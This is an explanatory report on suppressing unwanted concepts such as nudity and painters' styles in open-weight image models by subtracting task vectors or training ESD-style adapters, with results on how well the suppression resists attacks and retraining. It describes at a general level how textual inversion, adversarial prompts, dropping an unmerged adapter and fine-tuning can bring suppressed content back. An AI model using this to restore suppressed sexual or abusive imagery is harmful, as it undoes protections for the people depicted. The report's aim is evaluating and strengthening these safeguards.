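# Suppressing unwanted outputs in open-weight image models with subtracted and low-rank adapters, and how well the suppression withstands retraining

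## What are image models, adapters and concept suppression?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter because the company has published the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion and the FLUX family from the German company Black Forest Labs.

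Concept suppression means changing a model's weights so that it stops depicting something, such as nudity, a living painter's style or a real person's face. Researchers mostly call this concept erasure, though a model can stop drawing something while its weights still hold most of what it would need to draw it. Developers can suppress a concept with an adapter, which is a small file of changes to the weights. They can either train the adapter on the unwanted content and subtract it from the model's weights, or train it to suppress the content and add it.

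### From noise to picture

Most of these systems are diffusion models. In training, a program mixes random noise into a picture and the network has to predict the noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design on which Stable Diffusion rests. Their model does not work on pixels. A separate network, the autoencoder, first compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent, and the noise goes into that. The training objective is to make this quantity small, on average over pictures, noise and noise levels:

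‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the noise the program added, z_t is the noisy latent at noise level t, y is the prompt, τ is a text encoder that turns words into vectors, and ε_θ is the network's prediction.

Generation runs the process in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the latent, and the sampling program uses that prediction to estimate the clean latent, then moves to a slightly less noisy latent. Rombach and colleagues cite runs of 25 to 1,000 steps. At the end, the autoencoder expands the latent into a picture.

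Stable Diffusion's network is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it again. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers. In these layers, each region of the picture produces a query, each word of the prompt produces a key and a value, and each region takes in the values of the words whose keys match its query. The matrices that compute keys and values from the prompt are therefore an obvious place to intervene, and many early suppression methods modified them.

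### Guidance

A model that only follows its own prediction under the prompt tends to give varied pictures of middling quality. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the prompt at random, so that one network can predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each generation step the sampler asks for both predictions and combines them:

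ε̃ = (1 + w) ε_θ(z, c) − w ε_θ(z)

where c is the prompt and w is the guidance strength. The same formula can be written as ε_θ(z, c) + w[ε_θ(z, c) − ε_θ(z)]. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and a larger w pushes the picture further in that direction, at some cost in variety. The bracket also gives suppression methods something to work with: if c names an unwanted concept, it points towards that concept, and a developer can train the weights to move the other way.

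### What changes with FLUX

FLUX and the third generation of Stable Diffusion use flow matching. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, describe the variant in question, rectified flow, which joins each training picture x₀ to a sample of noise ε by a straight line:

z_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

The line runs from the picture x₀ at t = 0 to pure noise ε at t = 1. The network is trained to predict the velocity along it, ε − x₀, and generation follows the predicted velocities from noise back to picture. A perfectly straight path would need only one step, but in practice the paths bend. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary sampling takes 50 to 250 guided evaluations of the network.

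A velocity prediction can be converted into a noise prediction, because adding (1 − t) times the velocity to z_t gives exactly ε. The guidance formula therefore works for either target. *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls rectified flow models diffusion models for convenience, and this report does the same.

The architecture is a bigger obstacle. FLUX.1 is a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of tokens, and its sequence contains both text and image. Batifol and colleagues describe early "double stream" blocks that keep separate weights for the two kinds of token but let all tokens attend to one another. Then 38 "single stream" blocks process text and image together, after which the model discards the text tokens. The representation of the prompt changes throughout these blocks, whereas the U-Net receives a fixed one. FLUX.1 also has no separate cross-attention layer, which *EraseAnything++*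 (2026) gives as the reason suppression methods built for Stable Diffusion do not carry over directly. However, the paper reports that a linear relation between text embeddings and attention maps persists in FLUX, which later methods can target.

The open-weight version of FLUX.1 Kontext, with 12 billion parameters, is guidance-distilled, which means its developers trained it to produce in one pass what guidance would otherwise compute from two. A method that relies on comparing predictions with and without the prompt needs some adjustment for such a model.

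### Adapters

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. In its full form it can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory and leaves behind a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way for language models, low-rank adaptation, which has since become standard for image models too. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it:

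W = W₀ + ΔW, with ΔW = BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. The adapter holds r(d + k) numbers, while the full matrix holds d × k. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix at rank 4, the adapter holds 8,000 numbers instead of 1,000,000.

The saving limits the correction, which can change the layer's output only along r directions, whatever the input. Hu and colleagues conjectured that adapting a model to a task rarely needs more. On the language model GPT-3, whose matrices measure up to 12,288 across, they found that a rank of 1 or 2 could be enough, and that using a rank of 4 reduced the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

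A user can scale an adapter when applying it, so that W = W₀ + αBA, where α is the edit strength. Setting α to 0 leaves the base model (the model before any suppression) unchanged, setting it to 1 applies the adapter as trained, and a negative value subtracts the adapter. Hu and colleagues use the same letter for a different quantity, a scaling constant used during training. The counterpart for full fine-tuning is a task vector, which is the difference between all the model's weights after and before fine-tuning, and it scales in the same way.

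A developer can ship an adapter as a separate file, which the user's software loads alongside the base model, or merge it by computing W₀ + αBA once and publishing only the sum. A merged model is as large and as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues note that anyone who has the adapter can reverse the merge, since subtracting αBA gives W₀ back. A release with a separate suppression file includes the unsuppressed model, which a user can run by leaving the file out. Merging prevents this unless the base model is already public elsewhere.

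Adapters are now common. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study on finding adapters made for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), surveyed 63,288 image adapters on one large hosting platform. Among adapters whose rank could be read, the most common rank was 16, at 47.4%. Among those whose base model could be identified, 68.7% modified a model in the FLUX family and only 4.0% modified Stable Diffusion 1.5. The survey covers a single platform and doesn't measure how many people use the adapters or how many images they make. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about suppression experiments that used early versions of Stable Diffusion, because most of the adapters in the sample modify models that are built quite differently.

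### Why attention turns to the weights

A company that runs its own model can screen prompts, check pictures before delivering them and close accounts. Releasing the weights removes most of these controls, because anyone running the model locally decides which other programs run with it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* states that safeguards shipped alongside an open-weight model "can be trivially disabled", though it still considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

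Some open-weight image models can run on consumer hardware. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) announced a 32-billion-parameter model with a compressed version for consumer graphics cards. The company's *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a much smaller release, with 5.6 billion parameters, that includes a version meant for fine-tuning. According to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026), the company says suitable configurations need as little as 8 gigabytes of video memory.

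Research moved for the same reason. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, recount how early methods steered generation away from unwanted content while the model was running. People with access to the parameters could evade that, so later methods changed the parameters. Developers do this in practice as well: Batifol and colleagues report safety training for FLUX.1 Kontext, including adversarial training, against CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery. (A developer can also filter the training data beforehand, which is a different kind of measure.)

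But the weights are in the user's hands too. A claim that suppression works therefore needs to specify what has happened to the model since its release, and there are three situations to keep apart:

- Use of the model as released. The weights stay as the developer published them, and only the prompts and sampling settings vary. Hostile prompting belongs here, even when someone uses a search program to find prompts that slip past the suppression.
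- Ordinary further training. A shop fine-tunes the model on photographs of its furniture, or an illustrator on her own drawings. The data are harmless and nobody is trying to undo anything.
- Deliberate re-adaptation. Someone fine-tunes or edits the weights in order to bring the suppressed concept back.

The last two cases can involve the same tools but differ in data and intention. A good result for the released model doesn't show whether suppression holds in either case, because it was measured on weights the user has since replaced.

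### How experiments measure suppression

The most common measure for nudity is the exposure rate, the share of generated images in which a detector finds exposed body parts. If the detector flags 30 of 1,000 images, the rate is 3%. This rate is affected by the detector's errors, excludes sexual content in which everyone is clothed, and depends heavily on the prompts. Pham and colleagues formalize the problem with prompts. Ideally, one would measure the probability of an unsafe image over all the prompts people will use, but nobody knows that distribution, and attackers can change it after the developer has finished. Success on a fixed list of prompts therefore doesn't guarantee success on other prompts.

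A small sample can also miss rare failures. If a test finds no exposed images among 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level, or 10,000 images in a million.

Classifiers of inappropriate images judge the whole picture and may cover violence or self-harm as well as sexual content. Their results depend on the labels used to train them, so two classifiers can give different rates for the same pictures. If a developer trains the suppression against the same classifier that later grades it, the score may improve without a matching drop in unwanted content. Ho and Salimans raised a similar concern that an earlier form of guidance, which used a classifier's gradients, might get its good scores partly by fooling classifiers rather than by improving the pictures.

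A model that produces only featureless grey images has an exposure rate of zero, so experiments also need to check what the model can still do. Two scores are standard for this.

The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text. CLIP is a model that maps each to a vector in the same space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Because one number covers the whole comparison, a picture can score well despite a wrong detail or a distorted hand.

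FID, the Fréchet inception distance, concerns image quality. A network extracts features from a set of real images and a set of generated ones, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. FID does not measure how well images match their prompts, and a value is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated. Esser and colleagues compute it on features from CLIP instead of the usual Inception network, so their figures are not comparable with most others.

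The two scores can also rank models very differently. Esser and colleagues report both for ten training variants. Among the models they trained on CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, the variant with the best CLIP score (0.234) had the worst FID (147.7), while the variant with the best FID (89.7) had a CLIP score of only 0.219. A paper that reports only one score may omit damage that the other would have shown.

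Both scores are averages over large and mostly harmless sets of images. If suppressing nudity also spoils images of swimmers, classical sculpture and medical drawings, those images may be too small a part of the test set to change either score much. Detecting this damage requires separate tests on concepts closely related to the suppressed one.

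## How does subtracting an adapter suppress a concept?

To suppress a concept by subtraction, a developer first trains the model to produce more of it by fine-tuning on pictures of the concept. The developer then takes the original model and moves its weights in the opposite direction from the change that fine-tuning made. The fine-tuning uses the usual noise-prediction objective, so the suppression comes entirely from reversing the sign of the weight change.

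### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked out this idea for image classifiers and language models. With θ_pre for the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for those after, the task vector is

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it gives an edited model:

θ_new = θ_pre − ατ

where α is the edit strength. This is extrapolation: draw a line from the fine-tuned model to the original one and continue past it. Nothing in the definition fixes how far to go, so Ilharco and colleagues tried different strengths and picked one on held-out data.

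For an adapter, the same operation becomes

W_new = W − αBA

Image software subtracts an adapter when a user gives the adapter a negative weight. The minus sign applies to the product BA, because negating both B and A would leave the product unchanged and the software would add the adapter instead.

Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on CLIP, which can also classify pictures, using eight tasks such as recognizing car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. On the largest model, average accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general recognition test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to do badly on the task, lowered accuracy on that task to 3.9% but also reduced ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%. A random weight change of the same size left accuracy at 60.9% on the task and 72.9% on ImageNet.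 So the direction of τ causes the forgetting, and the small loss on ImageNet is about what any change of that size would cause.

These results have held up. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), a later paper on choosing which weights to edit, reran the original method under a stricter rule. The method had to forget as much as possible while keeping at least 95% of the performance on the control task. This left three CLIP models with between 20% and 24% accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten.

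The language-model experiment is closer to content suppression. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on polite comments instead reduced toxic outputs only to 1.8%.

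The 57% also points to a drawback of the method, which is that the developer has to build a model that is good at producing the unwanted content, and the law forbids this for some images. The adapter is also a hazard, because applying it with a positive weight adds the content instead of removing it. A developer would therefore want to merge the subtraction into the model's weights and keep the adapter private.

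### A worked example

Take a single layer with two inputs and two outputs, where the first coordinate stands for the concept and the second for everything else:

W = diag(2, 1)

Suppose fine-tuning on the concept raises the first entry from 2 to 3. The adapter is then ΔW = diag(1, 0), which has rank 1, and the edited layer is

W − αΔW = diag(2 − α, 1)

The table gives the layer's output for three inputs.

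| Edit strength α | Concept (1, 0) | Related input (0.6, 0.8) | Unrelated input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |

At α = 1, the layer still gives half its original response to the concept, because subtraction removes only as much as fine-tuning added, and the model could already respond to the concept before fine-tuning. A model that draws something well has little left to learn about it, so the task vector may be small compared with what needs removing.

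At α = 2 the response is zero. At α = 3 it is −1, a signal of the wrong sign that the later layers never received in training. It is hard to predict what a real model would draw from such a signal, but it could be some other object or a damaged picture.

The related input might be another painter of Van Gogh's period. Its first component shrinks at the same rate as the concept, because both are multiplied by 2 − α. No value of α removes the concept without also removing that shared component. The unrelated input is unchanged at every strength.

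The damage to expect therefore depends on how much concepts overlap in the weights. Ilharco and colleagues compared the task vectors of their eight classification tasks and found most pairs close to orthogonal (the cosine of the angle between them was near zero). The clearest exceptions were tasks that resemble each other, such as reading handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves a matching result: if task vectors are nearly orthogonal and fine-tuning has moved the weights only a little, subtracting one vector hardly changes the loss on the other tasks. This suggests that subtracting a Van Gogh adapter should do little damage to images of chainsaws. It gives much less assurance about Monet, or about swimwear when the target is nudity, because the vectors for such similar concepts may not be nearly orthogonal.

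### Where a real network departs from the example

In a real network, the adapter changes many layers at once. With two of the example layers in a row, the response to the concept is (2 − α)², which is 4, 1, 0 and 1 at strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3. At α = 3, the negative signs from the two layers cancel, and the response returns to its level at α = 1. Real networks have nonlinear functions between their layers, so such an exact return is unlikely, but the example shows that increasing the strength does not always increase suppression.

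More generally, for any smooth loss L, such as the error on pictures of the concept,

L(θ_pre − ατ) ≈ L(θ_pre) − α g·τ + ½ α² τᵀHτ

where g is the gradient of the loss at the original weights and H is its matrix of second derivatives. The worked example corresponds to the middle term. Doubling α doubles that term and quadruples the last one, and the terms the formula leaves out grow faster still. A small subtraction behaves predictably for this reason, and a large one may not.

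*Neon* (Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk, 2025) uses this expansion to explain a different application of subtraction. Fine-tuning an image generator on its own output makes it worse, but subtracting that change from the original weights makes it better than it was at the start. On ImageNet, FID improved from 1.28 to 1.02 for one model. When the loss curves upward around the original weights, the formula gives a best subtraction strength and predicts no gain at twice that strength. The experiments cover both diffusion and flow matching, the kind of training FLUX uses. This is some evidence that subtraction works in flow-matching models, though the one tested was small and the aim was picture quality.

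There is also evidence that the linear approximation is decent for modest edits. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that adding two task vectors to a model gives internal features close to the sum of the features each produces alone. It tested this at a strength of 0.4, but concept suppression in image models tends to need a much higher strength.

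### Suppression that does not depend on the prompt

Pham and colleagues applied task vectors to Stable Diffusion because they suspected that most concept erasure methods block little beyond the concept's name and closely related prompts. Those methods train the model to respond differently to the name. ESD, their main comparison method, fine-tunes the network against a written description of the concept.

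Pham and colleagues used textual inversion to check whether erasure depends on the input. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for a vector that, when fed in place of a word's vector, makes the model draw a given thing. They ran it at various distances from the name "Van Gogh". In the ESD model, vectors far from the name still produced Van Gogh pictures, so they call such erasure input-dependent. For their own task vector, they fine-tuned the U-Net on thirty pictures of the concept with empty captions, so that the change to the weights would not depend on any particular wording.

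They set out three definitions of safety, in which G(p) is the picture a model makes from prompt p and U is the set of unsafe pictures. Marginal safety is the ideal but unmeasurable probability of an unsafe picture over the prompts people will really use. Conditional safety takes the worst case over a fixed list C of prompts:

S_conditional = max over p in C of P(G(p) ∈ U)

A developer can compute this, and most methods in effect optimize it. Unconditional safety drops the list and limits only how complicated a prompt may be:

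L_uncond = the smallest L for which max over p in D_L of P(G(p) ∈ U) > ε

D_L is the set of all prompts of complexity L, for instance all prompts of L words. Suppose no prompt shorter than twelve words yields nudity more than 1% of the time, but some twelve-word prompt does. Then for ε = 1% the value is 12. A higher value is better, whereas the other two quantities are probabilities of failure and should be low.

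Nobody can search every twelve-word prompt on a real model, so Pham and colleagues built a toy model that draws handwritten digits from a "prompt" of eight numbers. They removed the digit 0 in two ways. First, they fine-tuned one copy to draw other digits when given the prompt for 0. Second, they fine-tuned the original model on zeros alone, ignoring the prompt, and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original.

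The usual test, prompting for a 0, hardly separates the fine-tuned copy from the subtracted one. The original drew a recognizable 0 in 98.2% of cases, the fine-tuned copy in 1.4% and the subtracted copy in 0.4%. Both copies drew the other digits correctly 97.3% of the time. Pham and colleagues then searched for prompts that would still produce a 0, trying every combination of L evenly spaced values for the prompt's eight numbers. For L = 5, that is 5⁸, or 390,625 prompts. At that setting, some prompts made the fine-tuned copy draw a 0 with very high probability. At every value of L they tried, even the most effective prompt for the subtracted copy was far less likely to produce a 0.

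This is good evidence for the mechanism, because an exhaustive search can't depend on a lucky choice of prompts. However, the search covers only the points of the grid, and ten digits are much simpler than the range of images Stable Diffusion generates.

### Choosing the edit strength

On a large model the developer needs some other way to decide how much to subtract. The method of Pham and colleagues, Diverse Inversion, uses textual inversion to build a test set. It searches the unedited model for a collection of vectors v₁, …, v_n that all produce the concept, under two constraints:

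- Sim(v_i, v_concept) lies between a and b
- Sim(v_i, v_j) lies between c and d for every pair

Sim is cosine similarity. The first constraint controls how far the vectors lie from the concept's name, and the second keeps them from all being versions of the same vector. The main experiments used 100 vectors, spread over five bands of distance from the name.

For each candidate strength α, the developer generates a picture from every vector and one from the concept's name. The Erasure Score is the highest CLIP similarity between any of these pictures and the name, so one picture that still shows the concept is enough to raise it. A second score measures damage to other concepts as the average CLIP similarity for six of them, including Picasso's style, a garbage truck and Brad Pitt. The developer plots the two scores against each other and picks a strength.

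The number of vectors affects whether the suppression withstands a fresh inversion. Pham and colleagues raised α until the Erasure Score fell below 0.24. With fewer than five vectors, a low α met that target, but a fresh inversion still recovered Van Gogh. Using more vectors required a higher α, and the suppression then withstood the same attack.

Diverse Inversion has two weaknesses. The first is that it searches the model before the edit, while an attacker searches it afterwards. Pham and colleagues accept this because adversarial prompts often transfer between a model and its edited version. The second is that the control concepts are mostly distant from the target. If the target is a French horn, testing the model on chainsaws and Angelina Jolie won't show how the edit affected trumpets, which correspond to (0.6, 0.8) in the worked example.

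For some concepts, subtracting the task vector from only some blocks of the U-Net preserved more of the model's ability on the control concepts at a similar level of suppression. The best blocks differed between concepts, so they have to be chosen for each one. Diverse Inversion can also be used to make that choice.

### Results on Stable Diffusion

Pham and colleagues tested ten kinds of object on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a classifier to detect whether each picture contained the object. When prompted with the object's name, the unedited model produced it in 77.9% of pictures. Subtraction reduced this to 10.8%, compared with 0.2% for ESD. After textual inversion against the edited models, the rate rose to 60.1% for ESD but was only 0.2% for subtraction.

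The 0.2% figure shows only that this particular search for an optimized vector failed. Typing the object's name is a better attack, since it still produces the object in 10.8% of pictures overall and 26.1% for French horns. A fair comparison uses the best attack on each method, and by that measure subtraction still suppresses the object far better, with attack success rates of roughly 11% against 60%.

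They also tried published adversarial prompts for Van Gogh and nudity. In the images they show, these prompts bypassed seven other erasure methods but not subtraction. They don't report an exposure rate for these tests.

Pham and colleagues say that robustness requires much higher values of α, which can damage unrelated concepts. They show this trade-off in graphs of CLIP similarity and do not measure FID. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer numbers, comparing seven methods on ten objects and three painting styles. Pham, Cohen and Hegde co-wrote both papers, so this broader test is not fully independent. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the concept. UCE rewrites the cross-attention matrices using a formula, and the ESD column shows the version that trains the whole U-Net.

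| Test | Subtracted task vector | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name as prompt | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Textual inversion | 6.2 | 31.8 | 71.2 |
| Adversarial prompt | 10.3 | 16.6 | 26.8 |
| Extra noise during generation | 11.0 | 27.7 | 21.9 |
| Finishing a picture begun by the unedited model | 6.1 | 36.9 | 62.1 |
| Unrelated concepts (higher is better) | 60.4 | 70.4 | 75.0 |

In the second-last row, the unedited model ran the first 10 of 50 steps. Here the attacks do beat the plain name, as expected, but subtraction still holds up better than ESD or UCE against every attack. However, the bottom row shows that subtraction lost 10 to 15 percentage points on unrelated concepts relative to the other two methods. Its CLIP score on those concepts is only slightly lower (29.4, against 30.7 for ESD and 31.2 for UCE).

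Lu and colleagues also tracked how the pictures changed as they increased the strength of each edit. With subtraction, the pictures' average CLIP vector moved away from the original concept roughly in proportion to the strength, much as in the worked example. With ESD, the movement levelled off. They take this as a sign that subtraction makes the concept itself less likely, whereas ESD mainly steers away from it.

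But subtraction made the concept less likely to appear without removing it completely. The edited model could still fill in a masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* when most of the painting was visible, and the result was recognizably *Starry Night*.

### Subtracting ready-made adapters

Instead of training an adapter, a developer might try subtracting one that somebody else has published. Xie, Sheng and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion XL in *Style Unlearning*, a student report from New York University. They applied 50 public adapters for an anime style and 50 for a realistic style at weights from −1 to +1.

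The pictures kept their content well, but they also kept much of their style. For anime, CLIP similarity to the style prompt varied only between 0.2507 and 0.2604. A vision-language model also rated how strongly each picture showed the style. For the realistic style, the average rating fell from 93.2 at a weight of −0.1 to 42.3 at −1. The standard deviation at −1 was 44, larger than the average, so some pictures must have kept the style nearly intact. For anime, the ratings went up and down without a trend.

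This is weak evidence against subtraction in general. The weights tested went no lower than −1, and both the worked example and Pham and colleagues' experience suggest that suppression can need a more negative weight. The prompts also asked for the style by name. An adapter trained by someone else has probably also learned things other than the style, such as a recurring character or pose, and subtracting it removes those as well.

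Even a vector trained for the purpose can vary with the fine-tuning settings. Kim, Han and Choe (2024), in *NegMerge*, found that accuracy on the material to be forgotten differed by up to 15 percentage points between settings. They therefore fine-tune 10 to 30 times with different settings and keep only the task vector entries whose sign agrees across all the runs, typically 5 to 10% of them. They reason that all the runs have the concept in common, while the disagreements come from the settings. They tested this on image classifiers, and it has not yet been shown to work on generators.

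Xie and colleagues had more success with a related idea. Using 857 public adapters, they computed a direction that separates anime adapters from realistic ones, and moved the weights along it. The anime rating fell from 94.2 to 47.5. Part of this drop may come from replacing anime with realism rather than only suppressing it, since the direction leads from one style towards the other, and their example shows an anime girl gradually turning into a realistic one.

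*Unmerge* (2026) constructs the subtracted vector from each layer's activations on the examples to be forgotten. The developer still has to possess those examples, but doesn't have to train a separate, hazardous model on them.

### Negative weights and negative prompts

Many image programs have a box for a negative prompt, and it is easy to confuse this with a negative adapter weight. A negative prompt works through guidance. Where the guidance formula would use a prediction without any prompt, the sampler uses a prediction for the unwanted text:

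ε̃ = (1 + w) ε_θ(z, c) − w ε_θ(z, c_neg)

The subtraction is between two predictions, it happens afresh at every step, and the weights stay as they were. A negative adapter weight changes the matrices before generation starts, after which the model runs as usual on whatever prompt it gets. (Hobbyists also speak of a "negative LoRA" when they load an adapter at a positive weight and put its trigger word in the negative prompt. That is a third arrangement, and it subtracts nothing from the weights.)

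A developer who releases weights cannot rely on a negative prompt, because whoever runs the model can leave it empty. Even when used, a negative prompt is weaker than subtracting an adapter. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, the ten objects still appeared in 28.6% of pictures with a negative prompt, and in 76.2% after textual inversion. Negative prompts can also have large side effects. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) used one to suppress Picasso's style and measured FID values above 90 on several other painters, while the paper's own method stayed below 8. And a guidance-distilled model such as the open FLUX.1 Kontext has no separate unprompted prediction for a negative prompt to replace. Subtracting an adapter doesn't require one, but the suppression experiments above all used Stable Diffusion models with a U-Net, and how well subtraction suppresses a concept in FLUX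 is an open question.

### Training after the subtraction

No one appears to have published an experiment that subtracts an adapter or task vector from an image model, fine-tunes the result, and measures whether the concept comes back. Pham and colleagues attack their models only through the input. The tests in the table above change the prompt, the noise or the starting picture, but not the weights.

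The studies that retrain models after concept erasure used erasure methods other than subtraction. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on harmless pictures after applying seven methods, including ESD and UCE. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) deliberately retrained models after applying six. The closest evidence on subtraction is a warning in *CATA* (2026) about removing several concepts in sequence by adding up a negated task vector for each. If two vectors change the same weight in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and a concept already removed may return. That warning concerns further removals, though, not fine-tuning on new pictures.

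So any conclusion about how well subtraction withstands retraining relies on a loose analogy with other methods, which vary widely in how well they last. Pham and colleagues showed that the suppression doesn't depend on the prompt, but only for weights left unchanged after the edit, so their finding doesn't establish whether it survives retraining.

Fine-tuning on harmless pictures may change the weights in directions nearly orthogonal to τ, in which case the suppression could last. It is less likely to last if someone retrains the model to restore the concept, because τ is by construction a direction that fine-tuning on a few dozen pictures can find. A larger α moves the edited model further from its original weights, so restoring the concept might take more training, but nobody seems to have measured how much more.

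## How is an adapter trained to suppress a concept directly?

A developer can also train suppression directly by choosing what the network should predict when a prompt names the unwanted concept, then fine-tuning it to predict that. The best-known method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). ESD changes some of the model's own weights instead of adding an adapter, but several suppression adapters reuse its training objective.

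### The target that ESD trains towards

Write P(x) for the probability that the base model generates picture x, and P(c|x) for the probability that the concept c describes that picture. ESD aims for a model whose pictures follow

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

Dividing by P(c|x)^η makes a picture less likely the more clearly it shows the concept, and a larger η strengthens this effect. If the base model generates two pictures equally often, and P(c|x) is 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the second becomes eight times as likely as the first at η = 1 and 64 times as likely at η = 2.

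This seems to call for a classifier that estimates P(c|x), but the diffusion model already contains the information. By Bayes' rule, P(c|x) is proportional to P(x|c)/P(x). The network's noise predictions with and without the prompt correspond, up to a scaling factor, to the gradients of log P(x|c) and log P(x). Taking the logarithm and then the gradient turns the formula into a target for the noise prediction:

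target = ε(z, ∅) − η[ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here z is a noisy latent, ∅ is the empty prompt, and both predictions come from a frozen copy of the base model. The term in brackets is the difference that guidance uses to move an image towards its prompt, and the minus sign reverses the direction.

Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the concept and 0.7 with it. The difference is 0.5, so at η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. At η = 3 it is −1.3. At η = 0 it would be 0.2, and the network would learn to treat the concept's name as an empty prompt.

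One round of training has four steps:

1. The model under edit, which began as a copy of the base model, partly denoises a random latent with the concept's name as the prompt.
2. The frozen base model predicts the noise in that latent twice, with the name and without it.
3. The training program combines the two predictions into the target.
4. The model under edit predicts the noise given the name, and the program adjusts its weights to bring that prediction closer to the target.

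Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such rounds, each with one latent. The developer supplies the concept's name but no pictures, because the training signal comes from the base model's response to the name. The latents in step 1 lean towards the unwanted content, but they stay noisy and the developer doesn't have to decode them into pictures. The method depends on the model having learned the name. If the name carries no meaning in the text encoder, the two predictions are about equal and there is almost nothing to reverse.

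Guidance amplifies the result at generation time. Say the edited model predicts −0.3 for the concept and still predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt. At a guidance strength of w = 6, the combined prediction is 7 × (−0.3) − 6 × 0.2 = −3.3, where the base model would give 7 × 0.7 − 6 × 0.2 = 3.7. So even η = 1 pushes the picture away from the concept about as hard as the base model would push towards it.

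### Which weights to change

ESD has two main versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the U-Net. ESD-u trains the other layers, which help draw a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it.

When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other painters' styles also lost some features they shared with his, whereas ESD-x mostly affected pictures whose prompts named him. They therefore recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which a model can produce even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. ESD-u also suppressed more in their tests on sexual prompts, where classifiers flagged 35% of the base model's pictures as inappropriate, 23% after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u, both at η = 3.

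Papers do not always use these labels the same way, so a result reported for "ESD-u" may involve a different set of layers from the original ESD-u. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) uses the label for a version that trains all the weights, and reports that this version can badly damage the remaining concepts while ESD-x largely spares them.

### What ESD achieved on Stable Diffusion 1.4

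The ESD paper's main results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early U-Net model. They are mostly of historical interest now, but they show the basic trade-off clearly.

For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues used 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the base model's pictures and in 134 after ESD-u at η = 1, which lowers the exposure rate from 16.9% to 2.8%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained on data filtered to remove explicit images, still produced 417 such pictures, or 8.9%. A larger η suppressed more and damaged more:

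| η | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 10 removes about half of the remaining nudity but increases the damage to ordinary objects almost fivefold. At η = 1, the model had already become worse at drawing objects, but the usual quality scores did not reflect this. FID improved from 14.50 to 13.68, and the CLIP score hardly changed.

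For painting styles, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. The base model's imitations averaged 3.21, which fell to 1.12 after ESD-x and to 2.22 with a negative prompt. Under ESD-x, imitations of artists whose styles were not erased averaged 2.92, so the erasure also weakened other styles somewhat. Genuine works scored only 3.85, which suggests the task was hard.

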